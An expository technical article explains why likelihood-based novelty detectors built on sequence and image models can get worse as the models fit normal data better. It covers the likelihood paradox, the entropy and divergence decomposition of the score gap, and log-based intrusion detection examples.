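# Why larger sequence models can be worse at detecting novelty

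## Detecting unfamiliar sequences by how improbable a model finds them

A sequence model gives a probability to each item in a sequence, such as a word in a text or an entry in a computer log, based on the items before or around it. Engineers use such models for novelty detection, which means deciding whether a new sequence comes from an unfamiliar source without having had examples from that source to train on. The detector flags sequences to which the model gives low probability. However, developers train and select these models to give high probability to familiar data outside the training set, not to give low probability to everything else. A model that gets better at predicting familiar data may therefore be a better or worse detector.

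The normal data define what is familiar, and a sequence from any other source is an anomaly, which many papers call "out-of-distribution". In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note that researchers use "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" interchangeably, although strictly novelty detection assumes that the training data are all normal, while anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal samples among them. Neither term implies harm; for example, a new employee who works unusual hours also produces anomalies.

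### How the detector works

Suppose an office keeps the logs of its file server over several months without known incidents. The first step is usually to cut the stream of entries into sessions or time windows, as *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language-model methods for log analysis, describes. A model then learns to predict each entry of a session from the entries before it. By the chain rule of probability, these predictions multiply into a probability for the whole session:

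p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so detectors work with logarithms. The surprisal of an item is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base 2 the unit is the bit: an event of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event of probability 1/64 has 6 bits. Surprisals add up where probabilities multiply. Dividing the sum by the number of items T gives the mean surprisal, which serves as the anomaly score:

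s(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The detector flags the session if s(x) exceeds a threshold. The table below gives an example with two sessions of four events each, using invented probabilities.

| Event | Ordinary session | Probability | Surprisal | Odd session | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log in | 1/2 | 1 bit | log in | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | open file | 1/2 | 1 bit | open file | 1/2 | 1 bit |
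| 3 | save file | 1/4 | 2 bits | copy to USB drive | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| 4 | log out | 1/2 | 1 bit | log out | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Whole session | | 1/32 | 5 bits | | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| Mean per event | | | 1.25 bits | | | 2.25 bits |

With a threshold of 2 bits, the detector passes the ordinary session and flags the odd one. Their scores differ only because of the third event.

Dividing by length keeps long sessions from looking strange merely because they are long, but it can also hide a single improbable event. If the same copy to a USB drive occurs in a session of forty events, and the other thirty-nine average 1.25 bits, the mean is only 1.37 bits and the session is not flagged.

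Working detectors follow this method closely. In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on benign log entries to find traces of long-running network intrusions. Their score is perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean surprisal and so ranks sequences in the same order. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) wrote each day of an employee's simulated activity as text, fine-tuned a model on employees with no recorded misuse, and scored each day by its mean surprisal.

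### What a detector's score has to achieve

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal sequences that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates anomalies from normal sequences without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal sequence, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

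If three normal sessions score 1.25, 1.5 and 2.5 bits and two anomalies score 2.25 and 3 bits, there are six pairs of one anomaly and one normal session. The anomaly scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 2 bits catches both anomalies but raises a false alarm on one of the three normal sessions. A threshold of 2.75 bits raises no false alarms but misses the anomaly that scored 2.25 bits.

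A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable. The benchmark that Otsu and colleagues used holds about 3 million benign log entries, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag some 30,000 of them for an analyst to review. Their system reaches an average AUROC of 0.93 there, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks it would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Angdembay has the same reservation about the insider-threat scores, since better ranking is not the same as better detection at the threshold used to send alerts.

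Developers usually judge a sequence model by a third number, its loss on held-out normal data, which is the mean surprisal of normal sequences it did not see in training. In the example above, this loss is 1.75 bits, the average of 1.25, 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose a second model lowers all three normal scores by half a bit, to 0.75, 1 and 2. Its loss improves to 1.25 bits. The AUROC rises to 1 if the two anomalies keep their old scores, but drops to 4/6, or 0.67, if their scores fall to 1.5 and 1.75 bits. The loss is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from normal sequences.

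The loss does not determine the false-alarm rate either. That rate depends on the highest normal scores rather than their average, and the operator can choose it. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes setting the threshold on validation data to meet a desired false-alarm rate. A poor model can meet a 1% target as well as a good one, at least while new normal data resemble the validation data. The two models differ in the share of anomalies that score above the threshold, which cannot be measured from normal data alone.

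*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a perfect model of the normal data is not the best detector. The normal data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anomalies come from the same curve shifted to mean 2. The model is also a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and only its mean can be adjusted. Setting the mean to 0 reproduces the normal data exactly, but the model then gives −2 and +2 the same probability, though −2 is far more likely to be normal. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC towards 0.92, because larger numbers now always score as more anomalous. This method is unreliable in practice because someone with only normal data cannot know on which side the anomalies will fall. If they had been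 centred on −2, the same model would have scored about 0.08.

The same pattern appears in less artificial cases. Li and colleagues trained image models of several sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them on pictures of animals and vehicles. The models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting the other pictures. Angdembay's study calculated the AUROC in two ways from the same model's predictions. Counting the surprisal of all tokens (the pieces into which a language model divides text) gave 0.66. Counting only the tokens that record behaviour, and leaving out those for the calendar and the employee's profile, gave 0.84.

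### From Bishop's proposal to the house-number result

The method is older than today's language models. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs unlike the training data were one likely source of error, so Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The measure is based on probability density, the counterpart of probability for continuous measurements. According to Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Bishop and several others in the 1990s set a one-sided threshold on density, so an input counted as novel if its density was too low but never if it was too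 high.

In 2018 two groups independently found that this rule can fail completely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of pictures of house numbers. They measured the fit in bits per dimension, the image equivalent of mean surprisal. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values of one image, this makes the house numbers about 3,300 bits less surprising than the photographs, even though the model was trained only on photographs. A detector with a one-sided threshold would flag the photographs before the house numbers. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, reported the same reversal with Glow on the same two collections.

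Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time and so is a sequence model in the sense used here. It also appeared with other pairs of image collections. For example, a model trained on clothing pictures gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. But when a model was trained on house numbers instead, it gave lower likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs, as one would hope.

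Explanations centre on simple visual patterns that the two kinds of image share. Researchers now call the reversal the likelihood paradox, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) both still treat it as a limit on likelihood-based detection. The 2018 experiments show that a competent model can rank anomalies as more normal than the normal data, but they do not show that larger models are more prone to this.

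### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is the familiar risk with large models. An overfitted model has in effect memorised its training sequences, so it gives them much higher probability than new normal sequences. A detector built on it therefore raises false alarms on ordinary activity. An overfitted model has a much higher loss on held-out normal data than on training data, and the standard remedies are using more data or stopping training earlier.

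Glow did not show this symptom. It scored 3.39 bits on the photographs it had trained on and 3.46 on new ones, while the house numbers scored about one bit lower than either. Nalisnick and colleagues also tracked the scores during training and found that the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout, so stopping early would not have helped. The model had generalised well to both new photographs and house numbers.

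Because probabilities must sum to one, a model that gives more probability to normal data must give less in total to everything else, but this does not determine which other sequences get less. Kirichenko and colleagues prove a short proposition to this effect for probability densities. For any bounded density, set of training points and finite set of anomalies, there is another density that equals the first at every training point, and so does equally well on the training objective, but is as high as one likes at every anomaly. The proof keeps the original density inside tiny balls around the training points, which together hold little of the total probability, and moves the rest onto tiny balls around the anomalies. The argument works for any finite set of points, so one can add the held-out data to the training points, and a good validation score therefore does not rule out such a density.

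A model has less freedom in assigning probability to sequences of discrete events than in assigning density to continuous data, because no probability can exceed one. But a log with 50 kinds of event allows 6.25 million different four-event sessions, and a few months of records will contain a small fraction of them. The model's architecture and training procedure determine how it distributes the remaining probability among unobserved sessions.

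### Four meanings of "a bigger model"

A model's capacity is how complex a pattern it can represent. "A bigger model" can refer to any of three separate sources of capacity, or to the amount of training data, which is not a source of capacity.

A "larger" model usually means one with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It can also mean one with more layers, the successive stages of computation between input and prediction. Two models with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of layers. A third meaning is a longer context, which lets the model condition on more of the past. In the file-server log, a context of one event shows only that someone has just opened a file. Several weeks of history could also show that this employee copies files to a USB drive every Friday, and the surprisal would then fall below 6 bits.

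The amount and breadth of the training data is a separate factor, although it tends to grow with the parameter count. More data from the normal source helps the model learn more precisely what is normal. Broader data from other sources may also teach the model patterns that anomalies contain, but it can help detection too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and pretraining on large datasets reliably improve results on image-classifier benchmarks, though those detectors use the classifier's features or confidence, not the likelihood of the input.

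Results from the log detector of Otsu and colleagues show why these meanings should be kept separate. Its average AUROC was 0.866 with no earlier log entries as context, 0.886 with one, 0.872 with five and 0.871 with nine. In a separate test, they swapped the underlying language model. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 0.900, and two models with about 1 billion reached 0.899 and 0.887. This is weak evidence about parameter count, because the three models come from different developers and, as the researchers suggest, tuning for dialogue may have hurt the larger two. Longer training did not consistently help either, since a plain language model did worse after 200,000 steps of fine-tuning than after 150,000. If a comparison changes more than one of these at once, it is impossible to tell which one changed the AUROC.

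## How a closer fit can shrink the gap between normal and anomalous scores

The score gap is the mean surprisal of anomalies minus the mean surprisal of normal data under the same model. Improving the model changes both means. If the anomalous mean falls more than the normal one, the gap shrinks and can become negative, even though the model has improved by the usual measure.

### Splitting the gap into entropy and divergence

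We write p for the normal source, q for the anomalous source and m for the model. The entropy of p, H(p), is the mean surprisal of its sequences under their true probabilities. It measures how unpredictable p remains to someone who knows those probabilities. A source that picks among eight equally likely events has an entropy of 3 bits per event, and one that always repeats the same event has an entropy of 0. No model can have a lower mean surprisal than H(p) on data from p.

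The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m), is the amount by which the model's mean surprisal on data from p exceeds that minimum. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every sequence its true probability. The mean surprisal of normal data is therefore H(p) + KL(p‖m), and that of anomalies is H(q) + KL(q‖m). Subtracting one from the other gives

score gap = [H(q) + KL(q‖m)] − [H(p) + KL(p‖m)]

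*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this decomposition to explain why image models assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. The decomposition holds for both discrete sequences and continuous data. All quantities below are per item, for sequences of equal length.

The two entropies depend only on the sources, so training cannot change them. Training lowers KL(p‖m), and its objective does not involve q. But the same parameters determine both divergences, so training also changes KL(q‖m), which may rise or fall.

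Suppose half of the events in the office's file-server log are file openings, while saving, renaming, deleting and copying to a USB drive make up an eighth each. If we assume for simplicity that the events are independent, the log's entropy is 2 bits per event. One anomaly is a program that only opens files, and another is a program that only copies files to a USB drive. Both have zero entropy because each produces only one kind of event. The table shows invented probabilities for three models, each fitting the normal log more closely than the one above it.

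| Model | Probability of opening | Probability of each other event | Normal mean (bits) | Only openings: mean (gap) | Only USB copies: mean (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 1/8 | 7/32 | 2.60 | 3.00 (+0.40) | 2.19 (−0.40) |
| Better | 1/4 | 3/16 | 2.21 | 2.00 (−0.21) | 2.42 (+0.21) |
| Exact | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2.00 | 1.00 (−1.00) | 3.00 (+1.00) |

KL(p‖m) falls by 0.6 bits from the rough model to the exact one. For the program that opens files, KL(q‖m) falls by 2 bits, so the gap shrinks and changes sign, and the detector stops working. For the program that copies files, KL(q‖m) rises by 0.8 bits, so the gap widens and the detector starts working.

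### Why a perfect model can rank anomalies as more normal

In the last row of the table the model is exact, so the negative gap cannot come from a poor fit. With m = p the gap becomes H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p), which is negative whenever H(p) − H(q) is larger than KL(q‖p). This happens when the anomalies are much more predictable than the normal data and consist mainly of events that are also common in normal data. In sessions of four events, the opening program scores 1 bit per event under the exact model. A normal session scores that low only if all four events are openings, which happens in 1 of 16 sessions, so the AUROC is 1/32, or about 0.03, counting ties as half. If the anomalies are at least as unpredictable as the normal data, a perfect model always leaves a positive gap.

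Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that the image reversals fit this condition. Photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than pictures of house numbers, and pictures of clothing are more varied than handwritten digits. In both pairs, the reversal occurs only when the model trains on the more varied collection. They did not measure how much entropy and divergence each contribute to the reversal, because entropy is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions.

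An experiment by Kim comes closer to testing the entropy explanation. Kim trained the image model Glow on photographs and then added random noise to the house numbers alone, which raises their entropy. Detection improved steadily with the strength of the noise, as the entropy explanation predicts, and the AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. But noisy house numbers are probably also further from anything the model learned, so KL(q‖m) may have risen too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

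Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss a competing explanation, which they credit to Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. If no house number could ever occur among the photographs, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero probability and so infinite surprisal. Real models do not, so on this account the fault lies in their fit. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt the premise, since even slight random noise on either collection makes the two overlap. The disagreement is about whether the normal source could ever produce the anomaly, and for computer logs it often could. An employee may well open four files in a row, and a thief who uses a colleague's account may do only things that the colleague also does.

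Reversals are uncommon in some kinds of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a likelihood-based detector on 47 tabular datasets. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one, a yeast dataset, where it scored 0.47. Eight of the 13 other detection methods also fell below 0.5 there, so the normal and anomalous examples were probably just hard to separate. Averaged over all 47 datasets, the likelihood detector had the highest AUROC of the 14 methods, at 0.86.

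### How the two divergences move in language models

Scaling experiments on language models show how the loss on unfamiliar text changes as the loss on familiar text falls. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six collections of text and code, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and measured their loss on other data. Since H(q) is fixed, any fall in the loss on data from q is a fall in KL(q‖m). They found that the two losses follow a curve of the form

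L_q ≈ K × (L_p − E_p)^κ + E_q

where L_p is the loss on the training source, L_q is the loss on the other source, and E_p and E_q are the values the two losses approach as models and training data grow without limit. K and κ are constants fitted to each pair of sources. In these fits both losses fall together, so KL(q‖m) falls along with KL(p‖m). The gap L_q − L_p shrinks wherever the curve has a slope above 1, meaning that L_q falls by more than L_p does.

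The fitted constants predict that the gap shrinks on one test set and stays about the same on another. When training loss falls from 2.97 to 2.47 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the predicted loss on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, falls from 4.75 to 3.72. The gap therefore shrinks from 1.78 to 1.25. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, the predicted loss falls from 3.05 to 2.56, and the gap stays at about 0.1. Models trained on web text with little code show a third pattern: as their loss on web text falls, they improve less and less on pure code, so the gap eventually widens.

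These are only analogies to novelty detection. For the question sets, the researchers scored the correct answer given the question, not a whole sequence from an unfamiliar source. Still, the curves show that a model can get better at predicting its own data without getting worse at predicting other data. They also show a limit to how far the gap can shrink, because E_q usually stays well above the loss that a model trained on the other source could reach.

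*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined what determines the curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training). Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing the number or width of layers, or the context length between about 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, did not. For example, two models with different architectures were trained on the same text collection, each with about 420 million parameters. Both had an average validation loss of 3.41, and their average losses on the test tasks were almost the same, at 4.70 and 4.68.

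If this carries over to detectors, the gap for a given set of training data would depend on the loss a model reaches rather than on its size as such. A smaller model trained long enough to reach the same loss as a larger one would have about the same gap. Whether the gap widens or narrows as loss falls depends on which sources the normal and anomalous data come from. However, both studies report average losses, which are not enough to determine how well a detector works.

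### The same gap can mean good or poor detection

A detector compares individual sequences, so the spread of the scores matters as well as their means. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_p, and anomalous scores an independent one with standard deviation σ_q. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal score then also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the gap and its standard deviation is √(σ_p² + σ_q²). The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

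AUROC = Φ(gap / √(σ_p² + σ_q²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The table compares three constructed detectors, with scores in bits per item.

| Detector | Normal mean (s.d.) | Anomalous mean (s.d.) | Gap | AUROC | Anomalies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (0.5) | 4.5 (0.6) | 1.5 | 0.97 | 71% |
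| B | 2.0 (0.5) | 2.6 (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.78 | 17% |
| C | 2.0 (0.2) | 2.6 (0.24) | 0.6 | 0.97 | 71% |

Detector B models the normal data much better than detector A, with a loss of 2 bits instead of 3. But its mean score is 1.9 bits lower than A's on anomalies and only 1 bit lower on normal data, and it catches about a quarter as many anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. Detector C has the same means as B but detects anomalies as well as A does, because its gap and spreads are all 40% of A's, which leaves the ratio in the formula unchanged. A shrinking gap therefore suggests that detection may have got worse, but doesn't prove it.

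Real scores need not follow bell curves. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, to show that a large negative gap with small spreads makes detection fail for most pairs of sequences, not only on average. When the gap is positive, the same inequality implies an AUROC of at least 1 − (σ_p² + σ_q²)/gap². This lower bound is 0.73 for detectors A and C, well below the bell-curve figure of 0.97. For B the bound is negative, so it gives no information about the AUROC.

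The spread depends partly on sequence length. If the surprisals of successive items are independent, the standard deviation of their mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. Detector B would match detector C on sequences 6.25 times as long, with no change to the model. In real logs, neighbouring events depend on each other, so the spread usually falls more slowly.

Length helps only if the gap is positive. If it is negative, a narrower spread makes the wrong ranking more consistent. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced images to between 30 and 1,024 approximately independent components and trained a model on each version. With varied photographs as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.35 with 30 components and 0.08 with 1,024. With the roles exchanged, it was 0.86 with 30 and 0.99 with 1,024. In both cases, the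 AUROC moved further from 0.5 as the number of components increased, but dropping components also discards information about the images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

### A worse fit that detects better

The bell-curve example by Li and colleagues, in which the true model is not the best detector, is simple enough to work out in full. Normal values X have mean 0, anomalies Y have mean 2, the model has an adjustable mean μ, and all three have standard deviation 1. Apart from constants that do not affect the ranking, the surprisal of a value x is (x − μ)². An anomaly therefore outranks a normal value when (Y − μ)² − (X − μ)² is positive. This factorises into

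(Y − X) × (Y + X − 2μ)

so the anomaly scores higher when both factors are positive or both are negative.

For the true model (μ = 0), the factors Y − X and Y + X both follow a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921. They are also independent, because X and Y have equal variances. The AUROC is therefore 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855.

As μ moves towards −∞, the second factor becomes positive for practically every pair, so only the sign of Y − X matters and the AUROC approaches Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921. Meanwhile, the fit gets worse without bound, because KL(p‖m) grows with μ².

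Intermediate values of μ show how the gap changes as training improves the fit. The two sources have equal entropies in this example, so the gap is the difference between the divergences.

| Model mean μ | KL(p‖m) in bits | KL(q‖m) in bits | Gap in bits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.72 | 6.49 | 5.77 | 0.919 |
| 0 (true) | 0 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.500 |

Moving μ from −1 to its true value during training improves the fit by 0.72 bits, but halves the gap and worsens detection. Starting from μ = 1 improves the fit by the same amount, but raises the AUROC from chance to 0.855. Nothing in the normal data distinguishes the two cases. As μ falls below −1, the gap grows without limit, but the AUROC barely changes because the scores spread out almost in proportion.

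The example proves that fit and detection can conflict, but not that they usually do. Li and colleagues report real image models in which a better fit does not bring better detection, but other evidence shows the two improving together. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared a diffusion model, a flexible kind of neural network, with simpler estimators such as a single bell curve, all fitted to the same learned summaries of images. The better density estimators detected anomalies better on two of three image collections. On the third, ImageNet-200, a bell curve was at least as good, possibly because the diffusion model had not trained well there.

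### Rankings that depend on how the data are recorded

Continuous data poses a further problem, which remains even with a perfect model and unlimited data. Density is probability per unit of measurement, so it depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a machine makes small cubes with side lengths x between 0 and 1 centimetre, and the density of the side length is 2x. A side of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a side of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the smaller cube looks more anomalous. If we record the volume, x³, instead, we must divide the density by the rate at which volume changes with side length, 3x², which gives 2/(3x). The larger cube now has a density of about 0.74 and the smaller one about 6.7. The ranking has reversed, even though the cubes are the same and side length and volume can each be calculated from the other.

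Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and capacity, whether a detector flags an object as an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions it receives. They prove that density scores violate this principle. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex region (one without dents or holes), then for almost any continuous positive score assigned to the points, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density at each point equal its score. Changing a single coordinate is enough. They also show that, for data with at least two dimensions, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Knowing that the data follow a standard bell curve in the new coordinates therefore does not make density scores reliable.

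For continuous data, a change of coordinates can change the sign of the gap, because it changes the entropy terms but not the divergence terms.

These proofs show that misleading coordinates exist, which rules out any guarantee that holds without assumptions about the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely design inputs to defeat a detector, although cameras and image processing transform data in ways nobody chose with anomalies in mind. Kim and colleagues' good results on tabular data suggest that ordinary measurements are often good enough.

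Le Lan and Dinh point out that the argument does not carry over directly to discrete sequences. Events have probabilities rather than densities, and renaming them changes nothing. But the scores still depend on what counts as one event. In the file-server log, opening a file has a surprisal of 1 bit and copying to a USB drive has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the software starts to record sixteen equally common file types separately, each kind of opening has a probability of 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits. The USB copy still has a surprisal of 3 bits, but the mean for normal events rises from 2 to 4. The program that only copies files therefore goes from 1 bit above normal to 1 bit below, even though the model is perfect in both cases. Unlike a change of coordinates, recording the file types adds information, yet it makes the detector worse at catching this anomaly.

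Le Lan and Dinh give the division of text into tokens as an example of such a choice for language models. This division also directly affects the mean surprisal. A text with a total surprisal of 12 bits scores 3 bits per token if the model divides it into four tokens and 2 bits if it divides it into six.

### Why the best test needs to know the anomalies

All these failures occur because the surprisal score depends on p but not on q. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, when both are known, the test that catches the most anomalies at a given false-alarm rate flags the sequences with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x).

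Flagging a sequence x adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the share of anomalies caught. With a limited allowance of false alarms, a detector catches the most anomalies by first flagging the sequences with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x). A surprisal detector instead starts with the lowest p(x), whether or not anomalies ever take that form. In the file-server log, four openings in a row have a p of 1/16 and, if the anomaly is the opening program, a q of 1, so their ratio is 16. Every other session has a ratio of 0. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.97, while surprisal under the exact model gives 0.03.

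In the example with bell curves, the ratio is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x. The best detector therefore flags large values, and its AUROC is the probability that Y exceeds X, or 0.921. The absurd model approaches this AUROC as μ → −∞ because it happens to put the values in the same order. For anomalies centred on −2, the best ranking would be the reverse, so a detector designed without knowledge of q cannot be best in both cases. Le Lan and Dinh cite a more general contemporaneous result that no test can be guaranteed to do better than chance against a completely unspecified source of anomalies.

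Scoring by surprisal therefore implicitly assumes a distribution for the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop had already interpreted low density as a ratio in which q is uniform, so that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor that fails by producing random readings, but poor for an intruder who imitates routine work. It also explains why the choice of coordinates matters, since anomalies spread evenly over side lengths are not spread evenly over volumes. The true ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies p(x) and q(x) by the same factor.

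In practice q is unknown, so detectors that use a ratio replace it with a reference model r. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that if the anomaly score is log r(x) − log m(x), its mean over anomalies is KL(q‖m) − KL(q‖r), in which the entropy of the anomalies cancels. For the score to work, however, r should fit the anomalies at least roughly as well as it fits the normal data, and whoever chooses r can check it only against normal data.

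## Patterns that normal and anomalous data share

A model can get better at predicting anomalies it has never seen, because much of what it learns from normal data also holds for them. Every entry in the file-server log has the same layout for the date, user name and file path, whoever caused it. Suppose a model that treats the characters as random needs 300 bits to encode an entry. Once it has learned the layout, it needs 40 bits for an ordinary entry and 42 for one left by a thief. It then learns which folders each employee uses, and the ordinary entry drops to 30 bits while the thief's rises to 50. Learning the layout saved 260 of the 270 bits saved on the ordinary entry, but it hardly helps to tell the two entries apart.

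When a model learns a pattern that normal data and anomalies contain equally, the gap between their scores doesn't change. The gap shrinks if anomalies contain more of the pattern and widens if they contain less of it or break it.

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) hypothesized that local features common to all images, such as smooth patches and edges, dominate the likelihood.

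### Limiting what an image model can see

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this hypothesis with models that can use only local features. They started from PixelCNN, which predicts the pixels of an image row by row, and restricted its input to a horizon of h pixels. Each prediction uses the h pixels to the left in the same row, plus the pixels in the h rows above that are at most h columns to the left or right, for a total of 2h(h + 1) pixels. Only the first layer takes input from neighbouring pixels, so adding layers does not widen this region.

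The normal data were small greyscale pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). The anomalies were handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the mean surprisal in bits per pixel, with the score gap in brackets.

| Horizon h | Visible pixels | Clothing (normal) | Japanese characters (gap) | Digits (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.17 | 2.54 (−0.63) | 1.54 (−1.63) |
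| 2 | 12 | 2.93 | 2.43 (−0.50) | 1.48 (−1.45) |
| 3 | 24 | 2.89 | 2.44 (−0.45) | 1.49 (−1.40) |
| 4 | 40 | 2.88 | 2.46 (−0.42) | 1.50 (−1.38) |
| 5 | 60 | 2.88 | 2.47 (−0.41) | 1.51 (−1.37) |

A model that gives all 256 grey levels the same probability uses 8 bits per pixel on any picture, so the gap between normal and anomalous images is zero. A model that predicts each pixel from four neighbouring pixels uses 4.8 fewer bits per pixel on clothing, 5.5 fewer on Japanese characters and 6.5 fewer on digits. Some of this reduction probably comes from learning that black is common and not from the neighbours. This model, which has the smallest context, already ranks both the characters and the digits as more normal than clothing, and by a wider margin than any of the other models.

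All three collections take fewer bits to encode at h = 2 than at h = 1. Beyond h = 2, clothing takes another 0.05 bits less, while Japanese characters take 0.04 bits more and digits 0.03 more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that collections of images do not share non-local features, so a model that fits those of the clothing predicts other images slightly worse. These changes are small, and results in their experiments with colour images varied by about 0.02 bits between training runs. But each step beyond h = 2 raises the number of bits for both kinds of anomaly, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

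The gap improves at every step of the table but never comes close to zero. The researchers also trained a standard PixelCNN, whose view widens with each layer. It uses 2.78 bits for clothing, 2.48 for Japanese characters and 1.50 for digits. This narrows the two negative gaps further, to −0.30 and −1.28, but its AUROC on digits is still only 0.07. This model also has more layers than the restricted ones, so the wider view may not explain all of the improvement.

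On clothing images, the standard model uses 5.22 fewer bits per pixel than uniform guessing, and the restricted model with h = 3 uses 5.11 fewer, which is 98% of the standard model's reduction. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the restricted model achieves 97% of the reduction. Information about whole objects, such as shirts or horses, therefore accounts for only a few per cent of the reduction, and it gets similarly little weight in a detector that adds up surprisal.

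### Extra layers with the same view

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the horizon at 3 and added layers instead. They trained these models on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The smallest model takes up 0.49 megabytes and the largest takes up 2.75.

| Added blocks of layers | Photographs (normal) | House numbers (gap) | Faces (gap) | Small ImageNet pictures (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 2.23 (−1.15) | 3.44 (+0.06) | 4.20 (+0.82) |
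| 1 | 3.28 | 2.16 (−1.12) | 3.37 (+0.09) | 4.07 (+0.79) |
| 3 | 3.25 | 2.13 (−1.12) | 3.35 (+0.10) | 4.02 (+0.77) |

The added layers lower the surprisal of every collection, including the three the models were not trained on. The drop is 0.13 bits for normal photographs, 0.10 for house numbers, 0.09 for faces and 0.18 for ImageNet pictures. A model that sees only 24 neighbouring pixels can learn little that is specific to its training photographs, so it uses the extra capacity to model texture that all pictures share. With the clothing pictures, widening the view beyond h = 2 raised the surprisal of anomalies instead. Larger models usually have both more layers and a wider view.

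The contrast is less sharp for colour images. When the researchers widened the view of a model trained on photographs from h = 3 to h = 5, its loss on normal images fell from 3.28 to 3.25, while its loss on house numbers barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.15. They suspect that a more flexible model would show the rise seen with greyscale pictures, but they did not test this.

Good predictions on unfamiliar data are an advantage in data compression. The largest of these local models, trained only on small photographs, compresses full-size ImageNet pictures to 3.24 bits per colour value, compared with 5.12 for PNG and 3.51 for the newer FLIF format.

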